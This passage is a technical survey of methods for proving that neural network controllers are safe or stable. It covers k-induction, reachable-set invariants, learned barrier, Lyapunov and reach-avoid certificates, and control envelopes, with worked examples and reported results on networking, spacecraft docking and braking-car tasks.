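A safe system can fail the one-step test because of states it never visits. Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D, with the transitions A → B, B → A and C → D. It starts in A, and only D is unsafe. The system alternates between A and B forever, so it is safe. But the set of all safe states, {A, B, C}, is not closed, because C leads to D.

k-induction can often prove safety in such cases without a better invariant. It has two parts:

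- **Base case:** on every trajectory from a starting state, the first k states are safe.
- **Step case:** whenever k consecutive states are safe, wherever the sequence begins, the next state is safe too.

With k = 1, this is the test that just failed. With k = 2, the base case holds because the first two states are A and B. For the step case, the only sequences of two consecutive safe states are A, B and B, A, since C has no predecessor and its successor is unsafe. The first sequence leads to A and the second to B, so the system never reaches D.

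The set {A, B} is also an ordinary one-step invariant, but someone has to find it. Using k-induction avoids this search but requires a larger formula, which for a neural controller contains several copies of the network. It also fails on some safe systems, no matter how large k is. If C could lead to itself as well as to D, a sequence that stays at C and then moves to D would break the step case for every k, but {A, B} would still be an invariant.

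### Three controllers from computer networks

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies k-induction to neural controllers with a tool called whiRL 2.0. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the tool alternates between two queries, one to find a violation within k steps of a starting state (bounded model checking) and one to attempt the inductive proof. It stops when it finds a violation, completes the proof or runs out of time. Marabou, a neural network verifier, answers both queries.

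The tool can also prove liveness properties. It searches for a sequence of k consecutive states, starting anywhere, in which the desired event does not happen. If no such sequence exists, the event happens at least once in every k steps. This is more than a liveness property requires, because it limits how long the event can take to happen.

Amir and colleagues tested three existing controllers. Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data into the internet. Pensieve chooses the picture quality of the next few seconds of a video stream, and DeepRM assigns waiting jobs to the processors and memory of a computing cluster. They proved these statements on a desktop computer:

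| Controller | Statement | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | if network conditions stay excellent, it eventually raises its sending rate | 2 | a few seconds |
| Aurora | if conditions stay poor, it eventually lowers its sending rate | 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | in poor conditions, the highest resolution is not its first choice | 1 | about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | if all queued jobs are identical, it prefers starting the second job to waiting | not used | a few seconds |

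The networks are small. Aurora's has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs and one output, and Pensieve's has 25 inputs. Even so, going from k = 2 to k = 5 on Aurora increased verification time from seconds to hours. The Pensieve result covers only single decisions, because a query with k = 1 contains one copy of the network. It also assumes, among other things, that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. A proof applies only to the property as formally stated, and later work corrected one of the whiRL properties.

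The DeepRM result holds however busy the cluster is, which reveals a fault in the controller. It prefers starting a job to waiting even when no processor or memory is free. Earlier work had found single examples of this behaviour, and the proof shows that it always occurs when the queue holds identical jobs.

These controllers suit k-induction because their inputs are sliding windows. Aurora receives three measurements for each of its last ten decisions. At the next decision, the oldest three measurements drop out, three new ones come in and the other 27 shift by one place. Five copies of the network have 150 inputs, but their overlapping windows cover only 14 decisions, which leaves 42 independent numbers. whiRL 2.0 passes the equalities between shared inputs to the verifier, which reduces the search considerably. Such an environment is also easy to describe, since most of the next state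 is a shifted copy of the current one. Zhou and Tripakis point out that such traits allow a network verifier to check a weaker condition than closure under one step, and that most control tasks lack these traits.

When a property is false, whiRL 2.0 can search for a similar statement that is true, which Amir and colleagues describe as a search for the second-best behaviour. For example, Aurora should never lower its sending rate in excellent conditions, but it sometimes does. The user chooses which limit to vary, in this case the size of the decrease, and the tool runs a binary search, calling the verifier at each midpoint, until it finds a bound that the decrease never reaches. This took a few seconds. Amir and colleagues call the result an invariant and the procedure semi-automated, because the user has to choose the form of the statement.

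The same search revealed differences between policies that reward did not show. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora to about the same average reward, then searched for the conditions under which each copy fails to slow down when it should. For some copies, failure depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent congestion measurements, while for others it depended on the absolute level.

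### A spacecraft that eventually turns towards its target

k-induction is harder when the environment follows physical equations and no window of past measurements links one input to the next. Mandal, Amir and colleagues, in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, tried it on a spacecraft docking task with four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. They measured distance as |x| + |y| and speed in the same way, because these formulas are easier to verify than square roots. The statement to prove was that after some number of steps k, either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount ε. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to fall by ε again and again until it was negative, which is impossible. The spacecraft must therefore move closer to its target at some point.

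The method failed on the original network, which had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and in many regions of the state space Mandal and colleagues found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started less than a metre from the target and moved steadily away before turning round. The team therefore changed the training to reward direct approaches, removed two speed-related inputs, replaced the activation functions with ReLUs and reduced each hidden layer to 20 neurons. They also trained on starting positions within 5 metres of the target instead of 150.

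The new controller passed, with a proof that needed 71 regions and values of k between 1 and 12. Half of the regions took less than two seconds to verify, but the slowest took 72 minutes, and the regions near the target were the hardest. The result does not yet prove that the spacecraft will dock. It guarantees that the spacecraft moves closer at some point, but not that it keeps doing so until it arrives, which Mandal and colleagues leave to future work. It also covers only positions within 25 metres of the target and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis.

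They had also tried dividing the state space into a grid and recording which cells the spacecraft could move to from each cell. If the graph of these moves had no cycles and no way out of the grid, the spacecraft would have to arrive. However, the approximation introduced cycles, and refining the grid did not remove them.

### Following the reachable sets until they close

Bacci and colleagues obtain an invariant from the forward computation. They compute enclosures S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on, and after each step they check whether the newest set, S(k), lies inside the union of the earlier ones. If it does, that union is closed under one step, because a step takes each set into the next and the last one into S(k), which the union contains. If the union also avoids the unsafe states, it is an inductive invariant. Kresse and colleagues use a similar test for their unlimited-time results, stopping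 when the new set lies inside the previous one.

The proof for the running example succeeds after one step if the enclosure is tight enough. Zonotopes give S(1) = [−0.7, 0.7], which lies inside S(0) = [−1, 1]. With plain intervals, each set is larger than the one before, so the test never succeeds.

Bacci and colleagues use template polyhedra, shapes with flat faces whose directions the user fixes in advance. For each direction, the method computes how far the next states can extend by maximising the next state's coordinate in that direction, given that the current state lies in the current polyhedron and that the network picks a particular action there. The ReLUs require yes-or-no variables, so this maximisation is a mixed-integer linear program. The policies choose between two actions, and the method solves a separate program for each combination of action, polyhedron and direction. It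 represents the network exactly. Errors come from the shape of the polyhedra and from replacing any nonlinear equations in the environment with a table of intervals.

The choice of directions can decide whether the proof succeeds, as the cruise control task shows. Rectangles limit each car's position separately, so the computed positions soon overlap and the method reports a possible crash. Octagons also limit sums and differences of variables, including the gap between the cars. But they still limit the absolute positions, and since both cars drive on forever, each new set lies further down the road and never fits inside the earlier ones. Bacci and colleagues chose directions that limit the gap and the speeds but not the absolute positions, so new sets eventually fit inside earlier ones.

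They tested three tasks with a limit of 300 seconds for each policy. The averages in the table are for the successful proofs:

| Task | Directions | Policies proved safe | Average step at which the sets closed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing | rectangle | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, measurement error | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
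| Cart-pole, 0.001 s per step | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s per step | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The policies had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 32 in the ball task. In the cart-pole task, a state is unsafe if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. The custom directions for this task limit only the pole's angle and its rate of change, and Bacci and colleagues place no limit on how far the cart rolls. Verification with rectangles and octagons failed on every cart-pole policy.

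The method needs less human help than Zhou and Tripakis's check, because the user names the quantities that matter and the computation finds their limits. The same directions also worked for many policies on the same task, but choosing them required an understanding of the physics. Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which did not work for any policy. It analysed the network once, in isolation, to find the range of observations for which each action was possible, and then used these ranges in place of the network.

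### Why finding an invariant is harder than checking one

A tool can check a candidate invariant by examining one step, but to find one it has to search through all possible sets of states. Amir and colleagues note that this search problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve it for every system. In a talk on their method, Zhou and Tripakis list discovery and checking as separate challenges, and their work addresses only checking.

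A failed check also gives little guidance on what to try next. It produces a state x inside the candidate set whose successor x′ lies outside it. Removing x means also removing every state that leads to x, which may eventually remove a starting state. Adding x′ means the set must also contain the successor of x′, and the additions may eventually reach an unsafe state.

The shape of the set is another difficulty, because verifiers work best with boxes and the natural invariants of most systems are not boxes. Suppose each step rotates a point in the plane by 45 degrees about the origin and moves it 10% closer. Every trajectory spirals in to the origin, so the system is stable. A disc centered on the origin is closed, but the square with corners at (±1, ±1) is not, because the corner (1, 1) moves to about (0, 1.27), which is outside the square.

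Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, address this by changing the coordinates. They take a finished controller and train a second, invertible network T that maps each state to a point in a new space, aiming to make a fixed box in that space closed. α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the box is closed, meaning that converting any point in it back to a state, taking one step and applying T again gives a point in the box. If the proof succeeds, the states that T maps into the box form a closed set in the original space, usually a curved one. The training needs no guarantee of its own, because a badly trained T can only make the proof fail.

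Song and colleagues found closed sets for all 45 of their test systems. A baseline method found none, but they had adapted it from a technique designed for a different problem, training the controller and the set together. A closed set proves safety only if it also contains the starting states and excludes the unsafe ones. The training steers the centre of the set towards a point that experts prefer, and the resulting centres roughly matched these preferences.

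### Policies that are invariant by construction

If the policy is not fixed yet, one can choose the set first and then build a policy that never leaves it. This requires a controlled invariant set, in which every state has at least one available action that keeps the system inside. Such a set depends on the environment and the available actions, but not on the policy. In the running example, suppose the action u must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. From x = 1, the best action leads to 1.1, so [−1, 1] is not a controlled invariant set. The largest controlled invariant set inside [−1, 1] is [−0.5, 0.5]. From x = 0.5, the action −0.1 leads back to 0.5, but from any larger x the state grows under every available action.

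Such a set is generally hard to compute, partly because each state has infinitely many possible actions. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) presents an interval method for environments whose model is partly a neural network. The method divides the possible actions into finitely many groups and tests one representative of each.

Even with a suitable set, training may fail to produce a policy that keeps the system in it. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly adjusts a network until no state in the set leads out of it. This took 625 iterations on a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the controller chooses. The method is not guaranteed to succeed, and some sets cannot be made invariant by any policy.

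*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) builds the guarantee into the network instead. The method applies to environments that are linear within each of several regions, and to sets that are unions of polyhedra. For these, it can compute exactly which combinations of state and action lead back into the set. When the controller runs, the permitted actions for the current state form a union of polyhedra. An ordinary network proposes an action, which goes through unchanged if it is permitted. Otherwise, a second network selects one of the polyhedra, and an optimisation step moves the action to the nearest point in it.

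In the running example without a limit on u, the permitted actions at x = 1 range from −2.2 to −0.2. If the network proposed 0, the system would apply −0.2. The guarantee holds before training begins, so training can optimize for performance. If the second network selects a poor polyhedron, the action may be less effective, but it is still safe.

Chung and Kousik compared this design with the iterative method on a double integrator and a safe set made of two polyhedra. The task was to imitate a given policy as closely as possible without leaving the set. Ordinary training gave an average squared error of 0.000008, but the resulting controller left the set from many sampled states. Repairing it restored safety but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet had an error of 0.3 and was safe throughout.

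The safe set can also come from a learned function, but that function needs its own proof. With an unverified one, about 0.7% of 3,000 test trajectories became unsafe. The number of polyhedra grew from two to between 5,000 and 14,000, although the system has only two state variables. Solving an optimisation problem for every decision also slows the controller. The main obstacle is that ShardNet needs a controlled invariant set as input. Chung and Kousik say this is why their method and similar ones have so far handled only simple systems.

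## Learned certificate functions

Most of the invariants described so far are boxes or polyhedra. A function V that assigns a number to every state can also describe a set, namely the states with V(x) ≤ β, and the boundary of this set can curve in any way V allows. If V is a neural network, one can search for an invariant by training V until its values satisfy inequalities that prove a property of the closed loop. A function that satisfies such inequalities is called a certificate function.

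### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function proves safety. In discrete time, V is a barrier function with threshold β if V ≤ β in every starting state, V > β in every unsafe state, and no step leads from a state with V ≤ β to one with V > β. These three conditions make the set where V ≤ β an inductive invariant. In continuous time there is no next step, so the last condition limits a rate of change instead. The function is then usually written h, with h(x) ≥ 0 on the safe side, and h may fall at a rate of at most a·h for some constant a > 0. This limit shrinks to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative.

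A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, proves that the system settles at an equilibrium, a state that the closed loop never leaves once it is there. The function is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, much as the energy of a swinging pendulum falls through friction. A common form of the last condition, with x′ for the next state and κ between 0 and 1, is

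V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

After t steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value. In the running example, where x′ = 0.2x, the function V(x) = |x| satisfies this condition with κ = 0.8.

Most systems converge only from some states, which form the region of attraction. A Lyapunov function usually certifies only part of this region, the states with V(x) < ρ for some threshold ρ. This part generally has a curved boundary, whereas α,β-CROWN works on boxes, and V often does not decrease throughout a surrounding box because the system may not converge from the corners. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues therefore require that, for every x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V shrinks by the factor 1 − κ and the next state x′ is also in the box. In the second case V(x′) < ρ, so the same argument applies at every later step, and the verifier needs to check only single steps.

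A function V that is very large almost everywhere satisfies this condition trivially, because hardly any state has V < ρ. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a term to the training loss that encourages a large certified region.

### One certificate for reaching and avoiding

A reach-avoid task needs both kinds of proof, and its goal is usually a region instead of a single equilibrium. Mandal and colleagues use one function V for the whole task, with constants α > β and ε > 0 and three inequalities:

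1. V(x) ≤ β for every starting state x in X₀.
2. V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal set G with V(x) ≤ β.
3. V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x in B.

V also needs a lower bound m, which every ReLU network has on a bounded region.

The proof takes a few lines. By the first inequality, V is at most β at the start. As long as the system has not reached G, the second inequality makes V fall by at least ε at each step, so V stays at or below β. Every unsafe state has a value of at least α, which is greater than β, so the system cannot enter one on the way. After t steps outside G, V is at most β − tε. Since V is never below m, this gives m ≤ β − tε, or

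t ≤ (β − m)/ε

The system must therefore arrive within (β − m)/ε steps.

The second inequality exempts goal states, so it does not restrict where the system goes after it reaches G. This does not matter for docking, where the task ends on arrival, but a system that keeps running needs a further condition, for instance that G is invariant.

In the running example, let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.1. The function V(x) = |x| fails as a certificate because unsafe states just beyond 1 have values just above β = 1, so no α greater than β works. Setting V to 1.2 on all unsafe states fixes this. Each step outside the goal lowers |x| by 80%, which is more than 0.08, so ε = 0.08 and m = 0 give a bound of 12 steps, although the system needs at most two. Using the natural logarithm of |x|, cut off below at ln 0.02, as V gives a tighter bound. Each step outside the goal then lowers V by ln 5 ≈ 1.61. With β = 0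 and m ≈ −3.91, the bound is 2.4, so the system reaches the goal within two steps.

Mandal and colleagues set β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷. Even if their V never fell below zero, the bound would be ten million steps, or nearly four months at one step per second. Most of the controllers they simulated docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. The certificate proves that the spacecraft arrives, but its bound on the arrival time is too loose to be useful in practice. A larger ε would tighten the bound but make the inequality harder to satisfy.

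### Why a trained certificate still needs a verifier

During training, the program samples states and penalizes violations of the inequalities by adding to the loss wherever V is too high at an initial state or falls too little in a step. A loss of zero means that the inequalities hold at the sampled states, but the proof needs the second inequality to hold at every state that a trajectory visits. If V rises at one unsampled state, the proof fails for every trajectory that passes through it. Even a small region of such states can affect many trajectories, because the policy can steer them through it.

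Some researchers train certificates on data without verifying them, relying on the intuition that violations become rarer as the data grow. Mandal and colleagues point out that such methods cannot give a rigorous guarantee. Chung and Kousik's test of an unverified safety function shows that the remaining violations can matter.

Sampling can be difficult because the region of attraction may be a tiny part of the training domain. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a cart-pole experiment in which the region of attraction found filled less than 1% of the domain. Uniform random sampling would have placed almost every point outside it.

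The usual remedy is to let a verifier choose the difficult training examples. Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. In Mandal and colleagues' version, reinforcement learning first produces a controller, and then a loop begins:

1. Train V and the controller together on the sampled states until the loss is zero.
2. Ask a network verifier for a state that violates one of the inequalities.
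3. If it finds one, add several states from the neighbourhood to the training data and go back to step 1.
4. If it proves that there is none, stop.

Adding neighbouring states to the training data, as well as the counterexample itself, makes training less likely to correct the network at that one point while leaving it wrong nearby. Only the final verifier call provides the guarantee, so training can use any heuristic that works.

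The loop is not guaranteed to end. Repairing V in one place can spoil it in another, and Li and colleagues observed in their two-stage study that, from a poor starting point, counterexamples accumulate until training fails. They therefore begin with a stage that uses no counterexamples. In this stage, they train V towards a function that is zero at the equilibrium and approaches 1 at the exact edge of the region of attraction, an idea from the mathematician Vladimir Zubov. They use the current V to estimate where the edge lies and sample states on both sides of it. They also enlarge the training domain to include the farthest states that converging trajectories visit. The counterexample loop starts after this stage. The resulting regions of attraction had between 5 and 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods.

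### A spacecraft that docks within a speed limit

Mandal and colleagues tested reach-avoid certificates on the four-variable docking task for which they had been unable to complete a proof by k-induction. The controller sets the thrust along each axis, up to 1 newton, for a 12-kilogram spacecraft. The spacecraft starts at rest in a square written [−*a*, *a*], which extends *a* metres from the target in each direction, and has to reach a smaller square 0.7 metres wide. A state is unsafe if the spacecraft is more than a metre outside the starting square or exceeds a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second plus about 2 millimetres per second for each metre of distance from the target.

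This is the curved speed limit that Sasaki and colleagues blamed for the failure of the competition's tools. In their companion paper on aerospace controllers, Mandal and colleagues replace the length of each vector in the formula with the largest of the vector's projections onto 400 directions. The resulting piecewise linear bounds are accurate to about 0.003%, and a verifier for ReLU networks can handle them. Mandal and colleagues choose the bounds so that every state that breaks the true limit also breaks the approximate one.

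Before attempting any proof, Mandal and colleagues trained controllers of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and ran each from 4,000 random starts:

| Hidden layers | Trials that docked | Trials that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 × 8 | 100% | 11% |
| 2 × 16 | 100% | 30% |
| 2 × 32 | 100% | 5% |
| 2 × 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 × 64 | 99% | 100% |
| 2 × 200 | 100% | 92% |

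Nearly all the networks learned to dock, but their safety varied erratically with size. The 2 × 32 controller docked in every trial but broke the safety rules in 95% of them. Only the 2 × 64 controller both docked and obeyed the safety rules in every trial.

For the proofs, the team chose a controller with two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and a certificate with two layers of 30. These were about the smallest networks for which the counterexample loop finished in a reasonable time. The verifier was Marabou, and each run had a 12-hour limit.

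They also gave some of the certificates a filter, a piece of ordinary code around the network that sets V to −10 on goal states and 1.2 on unsafe states. The network computes V only for the states in between. The third inequality then holds automatically, and the second becomes easier to learn. Without a filter, an untrained V may assign a high value to part of the goal, so that a step into the goal counts as a violation. With a filter, the verifier has to check only that each step lowers V enough or reaches the goal, and that it never leads to an unsafe state. The table shows how many of five runs succeeded, with the average time of the successful ones:

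| Starting square | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1 of 5, 3.0 hours | 5 of 5, 1.4 hours |
| [−2, 2] | none | 5 of 5, 1.9 hours |
| [−3, 3] | none | 2 of 5, 1.8 hours |
| [−4, 4] | none | none |
| [−5, 5] | none | none |

### A chain of certificates

A single certificate therefore worked only within about three metres of the target. To go further, Mandal and colleagues reuse what they have already proved. Suppose that a controller π₀ with certificate V₀ docks safely from every state with V₀(x) ≤ β. A second controller, π₁, then only has to bring the spacecraft from a larger starting square into that region, from which π₀ can dock. Its own certificate, V₁, proves that it does so safely. A third controller can then aim for the region where V₁(x) ≤ β, and so on.

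At run time, a rule picks the innermost stage whose starting square contains the spacecraft. When the spacecraft enters the next region inwards, the rule switches to that region's controller. Each region is a set of four-dimensional states, so the switch depends on velocity as well as position. A spacecraft that arrives in the right place too fast has not yet reached its intermediate goal. Every stage ends after finitely many steps, so the whole chain does too. The inner stages treat more states as unsafe than the outer ones, so a controller that satisfies its own stage's safety rule also satisfies the overall rule.

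The longest chain had five stages and covered starts up to 11 metres away along each axis:

| Stage | Starting square | Goal | Fastest of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−3, 3] | docking square | 61 minutes |
| 2 | [−5, 5] | region certified in stage 1 | 48 minutes |
| 3 | [−7, 7] | region certified in stage 2 | 44 minutes |
| 4 | [−9, 9] | region certified in stage 3 | 63 minutes |
| 5 | [−11, 11] | region certified in stage 4 | 129 minutes |

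The stages take about 5.7 hours in total and yield a starting area 13 times as large as the largest achieved with a single certificate. This figure counts only the fastest run at each stage, so it assumes that five attempts can run in parallel and that the next stage continues from whichever finishes first. All five attempts succeeded at each later stage, compared with two of five at the first.

Each verification query involves the certificate of only one earlier stage. Mandal and colleagues considered a larger goal that would include the regions of all earlier stages, but each further stage would have added another network to the query, and the computation required soon became prohibitive.

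The chain has a price. A person has to choose the sequence of squares, and the choice matters: one sequence certified [−6, 6] in 2.7 hours and another took 5.2. The method gives no rule for choosing well, and Mandal and colleagues name this as future work. They also retrain the controller inside the loop, so the proof applies to five small networks that did not exist beforehand. This work does not settle whether the benchmark's original, much larger controller is safe. Finally, the model contains no disturbance. (Under random noise, a certificate has to fall on average instead of at every step.)

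### Faster checks with linear bounds

Marabou splits the problem into cases for individual ReLUs. Other teams check certificates with linear bound propagation, the technique behind α,β-CROWN. In discrete time this requires few changes to the method, because V(x), V(x′) and the dynamics are all parts of one function. In continuous time, the condition on V involves its rate of change along a trajectory, which is the dot product of V's gradient and the state's velocity. The verifier must therefore bound the gradient of a neural network as well as its output.

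Until recently, researchers mostly used dReal, an SMT solver for formulas with nonlinear functions, for this verification. Li and colleagues, in the two-stage study, extended α,β-CROWN to bound gradients and verified their Lyapunov functions between 40 and 10,000 times faster than dReal. They exclude from verification a small region around the equilibrium, where a learned V is seldom exactly zero and the condition fails by tiny amounts. They prove that every trajectory from the certified region enters this small region and stays there, which for most practical purposes is as good as convergence to a point.

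*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) does the same for barrier functions. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product of matrices, one per layer. The method bounds the last matrix, multiplies it by bounds on the one before, and works back to the input. It combines the result with linear bounds on the dynamics and checks the barrier condition on small simplices, the generalisation of triangles to more dimensions. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the simplex at its longest edge and tries again. It also bounds the condition from the other side, so it can sometimes prove that a candidate is not a barrier function.

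For two systems whose barrier functions had two layers of 64 neurons, the checks took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal. On two others dReal ran out of time. One of these had a barrier function with three layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, which the new method verified in 145 seconds. Even the slowest check, which went through three million simplices, took no more than 36 minutes on a consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. The method has therefore made larger certificate networks practical to verify, but the number of state variables is still small. The largest system, a cart-pole, had four.

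### Some safe action, or the policy's action

Vertovec and colleagues verify control barrier functions. For h to be a control barrier function, every state with h(x) ≥ 0 must have at least one available action that keeps h from falling too fast. This condition shows that the set of these states is a controlled invariant set, but it does not show that a particular neural network chooses such an action.

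In the running example, with actions limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, the interval [−0.5, 0.5] is a controlled invariant set, so a certificate can show that some safe action exists at every state in it. The certificate remains valid even if the policy is unsafe. For example, a policy that always outputs 0 leaves the interval by moving the state from 0.5 to 0.6.

Li and colleagues give both conditions in their tutorial. For a given policy, the verifier substitutes π(x) for the action and checks the inequality for every x. For the weaker statement, it uses the best action available at each x. In the systems they consider, the action enters the rate of change linearly, so the best action is always at a corner of the permitted range and the verifier only has to compare the corners.

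The weaker statement is worth verifying because it does not depend on the policy, so it remains true after retraining. A safety filter can also use the verified function at run time to replace any action that would break the condition. The guarantee then covers the policy together with its filter, provided that the filter finds a suitable action at every decision. Anyone who wants to run the network without a filter has to prove the stronger statement, as Mandal and colleagues did for their spacecraft.

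### Training on the verifier's own bounds

A counterexample loop removes the violations it finds, but it does not make the remaining proof easy. A network may satisfy the inequalities everywhere and still produce bounds so loose that the verifier has to split the state space into a huge number of boxes. Shi and colleagues cite a planar quadrotor whose controller had to estimate the quadrotor's state from sensor readings alone. Verification took 8.9 hours after training with a counterexample loop.

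Their alternative, certified training, puts the verifier's bounds into the loss. Linear bound propagation consists of ordinary matrix operations, so the training program can compute how changing each weight would alter the final bound and adjust the weights accordingly. A single bound over the whole region would be far too loose to guide training, so the program divides the region into boxes and bounds each one separately. After each pass through the data, it splits the boxes it cannot yet verify along whichever dimension reduces the loss most. It also keeps searching for counterexamples. The final run of α,β-CROWN starts from the boxes produced during training.

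This reduced the time from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and made the certified region 164 times as large. For a planar quadrotor whose controller receives the full state (position, tilt and their rates of change), verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the certified region became 16 times as large. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues report a smaller speed-up of five times for the planar quadrotor, but give the same explanation, that the network has trained on the quantity the verifier computes.

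Certified training does not help someone who wants to keep an existing reinforcement learning policy unchanged, because it trains the controller together with the Lyapunov function. Its loss also favors convergence and a large region of attraction rather than the original task's reward, so it is better suited to cases where stability is the main requirement.

### Contraction metrics

A Lyapunov function proves convergence to one equilibrium. A drone that follows a moving path has no single equilibrium, so the proof must show that it converges to the path, whatever the path is. Contraction provides such a proof. A closed loop is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially. This condition also keeps errors in a reachability computation bounded.

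A contraction metric is a measure of distance under which every step of the system brings any two states closer by at least a fixed percentage. Whether such a percentage exists depends on how distance is measured. In the system p′ = 0.5p + 2q, q′ = 0.5q, two states that differ only by 1 in q differ by 2 in p and 0.5 in q one step later. They are farther apart in ordinary distance, although the system converges in the long run. If distance is instead the difference in p plus ten times the difference in q, it falls from 10 to 7 for these two states, and every step shrinks every distance by at least 30%. A contraction metric may weight the variables differently in different parts of the state space, and a neural network can learn the weights.

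In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained such a metric together with a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Both networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The certified region extends 10 metres from the centre in each direction and includes speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis and tilts up to 22.5 degrees. The certificate's loss includes the verifier's bounds, so a loss of zero is itself the proof. They began training on a region scaled down to 1% and enlarged it each time the loss reached zero. The whole process took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

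The central check is on a 10 × 10 matrix that varies over the region. Bound propagation gives an interval for each of its 100 entries, and checking every combination of endpoints would take 2¹⁰⁰ cases. A theorem from 1994 reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can check in parallel. The number still doubles with each additional state variable, so a system with 30 state variables would need about a billion cases for each part of the region.

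This is the largest state space among the certificates described here, but the guarantee is also weaker than the others. It holds for two trajectories only while both trajectories and the shortest path between them stay inside the certified region. Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove that trajectories stay inside, and in their simulations some left the region before the controller brought them back. The method also does not limit the control inputs, although real rotors have a limited response speed. They leave both problems to future work. For discrete-time systems, the tutorial by Li and colleagues solves the first problem by using a Lyapunov function to prove that the region is invariant, then checking contraction only for states inside it.

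## Reusing the safety proof of a conventional controller

Some certificates show only that a safe action exists in every state. Such a certificate proves a particular network safe if the network always picks one of the safe actions. For some machines, control engineers have already worked out which actions are safe in each state and proved that any controller restricted to those actions stays safe forever. They call this set of permitted actions a control envelope. The proof also applies to any network that never leaves the envelope, so only the network's individual decisions still need to be checked. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE.

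### The envelope of a braking car

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d and can brake at a rate of up to b. At full braking it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so it can still avoid a crash as long as

v² ≤ 2b·d

The controller chooses an acceleration a, which is negative for braking and never below −b. The car keeps this acceleration for one control period of T seconds. Its speed is then v + aT and its distance is d − vT − aT²/2. To be able to stop from there, it needs

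(v + aT)² ≤ 2b·(d − vT − aT²/2)

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(a + b)·T·(2v + aT) ≤ 2b·d − v²

The right side is the car's current safety margin, and the left side is how much of it the action uses up. Full braking, a = −b, uses none, so the envelope always permits it. During the period the margin shrinks at the rate 2v(a + b), which is never negative, so the margin is smallest at the end and only needs to be checked there. If the car would stop within the period, the condition is that it stops in time, v² ≤ −2a·d.

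If v = 20 metres per second, b = 5 metres per second squared and T = 0.1 seconds, the margin at 45 metres from the obstacle is 50. Coasting (a = 0) uses 20 of it, so the car may coast. At 41 metres the margin is only 10, and the car has to brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared or more.

Suppose a neural network chooses a vehicle's acceleration a, where v is the speed, b is the braking deceleration and d is the distance available for stopping. The vehicle can still stop in time if v² ≤ 2b·d. If the network's output meets the conventional controller's proven condition on a in every such state, these states form an inductive invariant: a vehicle that starts in one of them never leaves the set, so it stays safe for unlimited time.

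### From the proof to a condition on the network

VerSAILLE generalises this calculation in four steps:

1. Write the envelope and the physics as a program in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems in which software decisions alternate with continuous motion. Such a program can choose any value that passes a test, follow a differential equation for a while, and repeat a block any number of times. The safety claim has the form start → [(control; motion)*] safe. It means that from any allowed start, after any number of rounds and whatever the program chooses, the state is safe.
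2. Prove the claim in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, or take a proof from the literature. The proof rests on a loop invariant, which in the example is v² ≤ 2b·d. This is an inductive invariant for all permitted actions at once.
3. Extract from the envelope a formula about the state and the action that holds only if the envelope permits the action. An existing technique called ModelPlex does this and proves the result correct.
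4. Ask a network verifier for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action violates the formula. If there is none, the closed loop with the network is safe for unlimited time.

The verifier doesn't need to model the physics, because step 2 already covers it, including the motion between two decisions. After retraining, only step 4 has to run again. A failure in step 4 is less conclusive than a success, because an envelope can exclude harmless actions.

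### Checking polynomial conditions

The condition for the braking car contains v², a² and the product a·v, but the verifiers that Teuber and colleagues wanted to use accept only linear inequalities. These verifiers also require conditions to have a simple logical form, and realistic envelopes combine many cases. The conditions for collision avoidance, for example, contained up to 112 distinct inequalities, nested nine levels deep.

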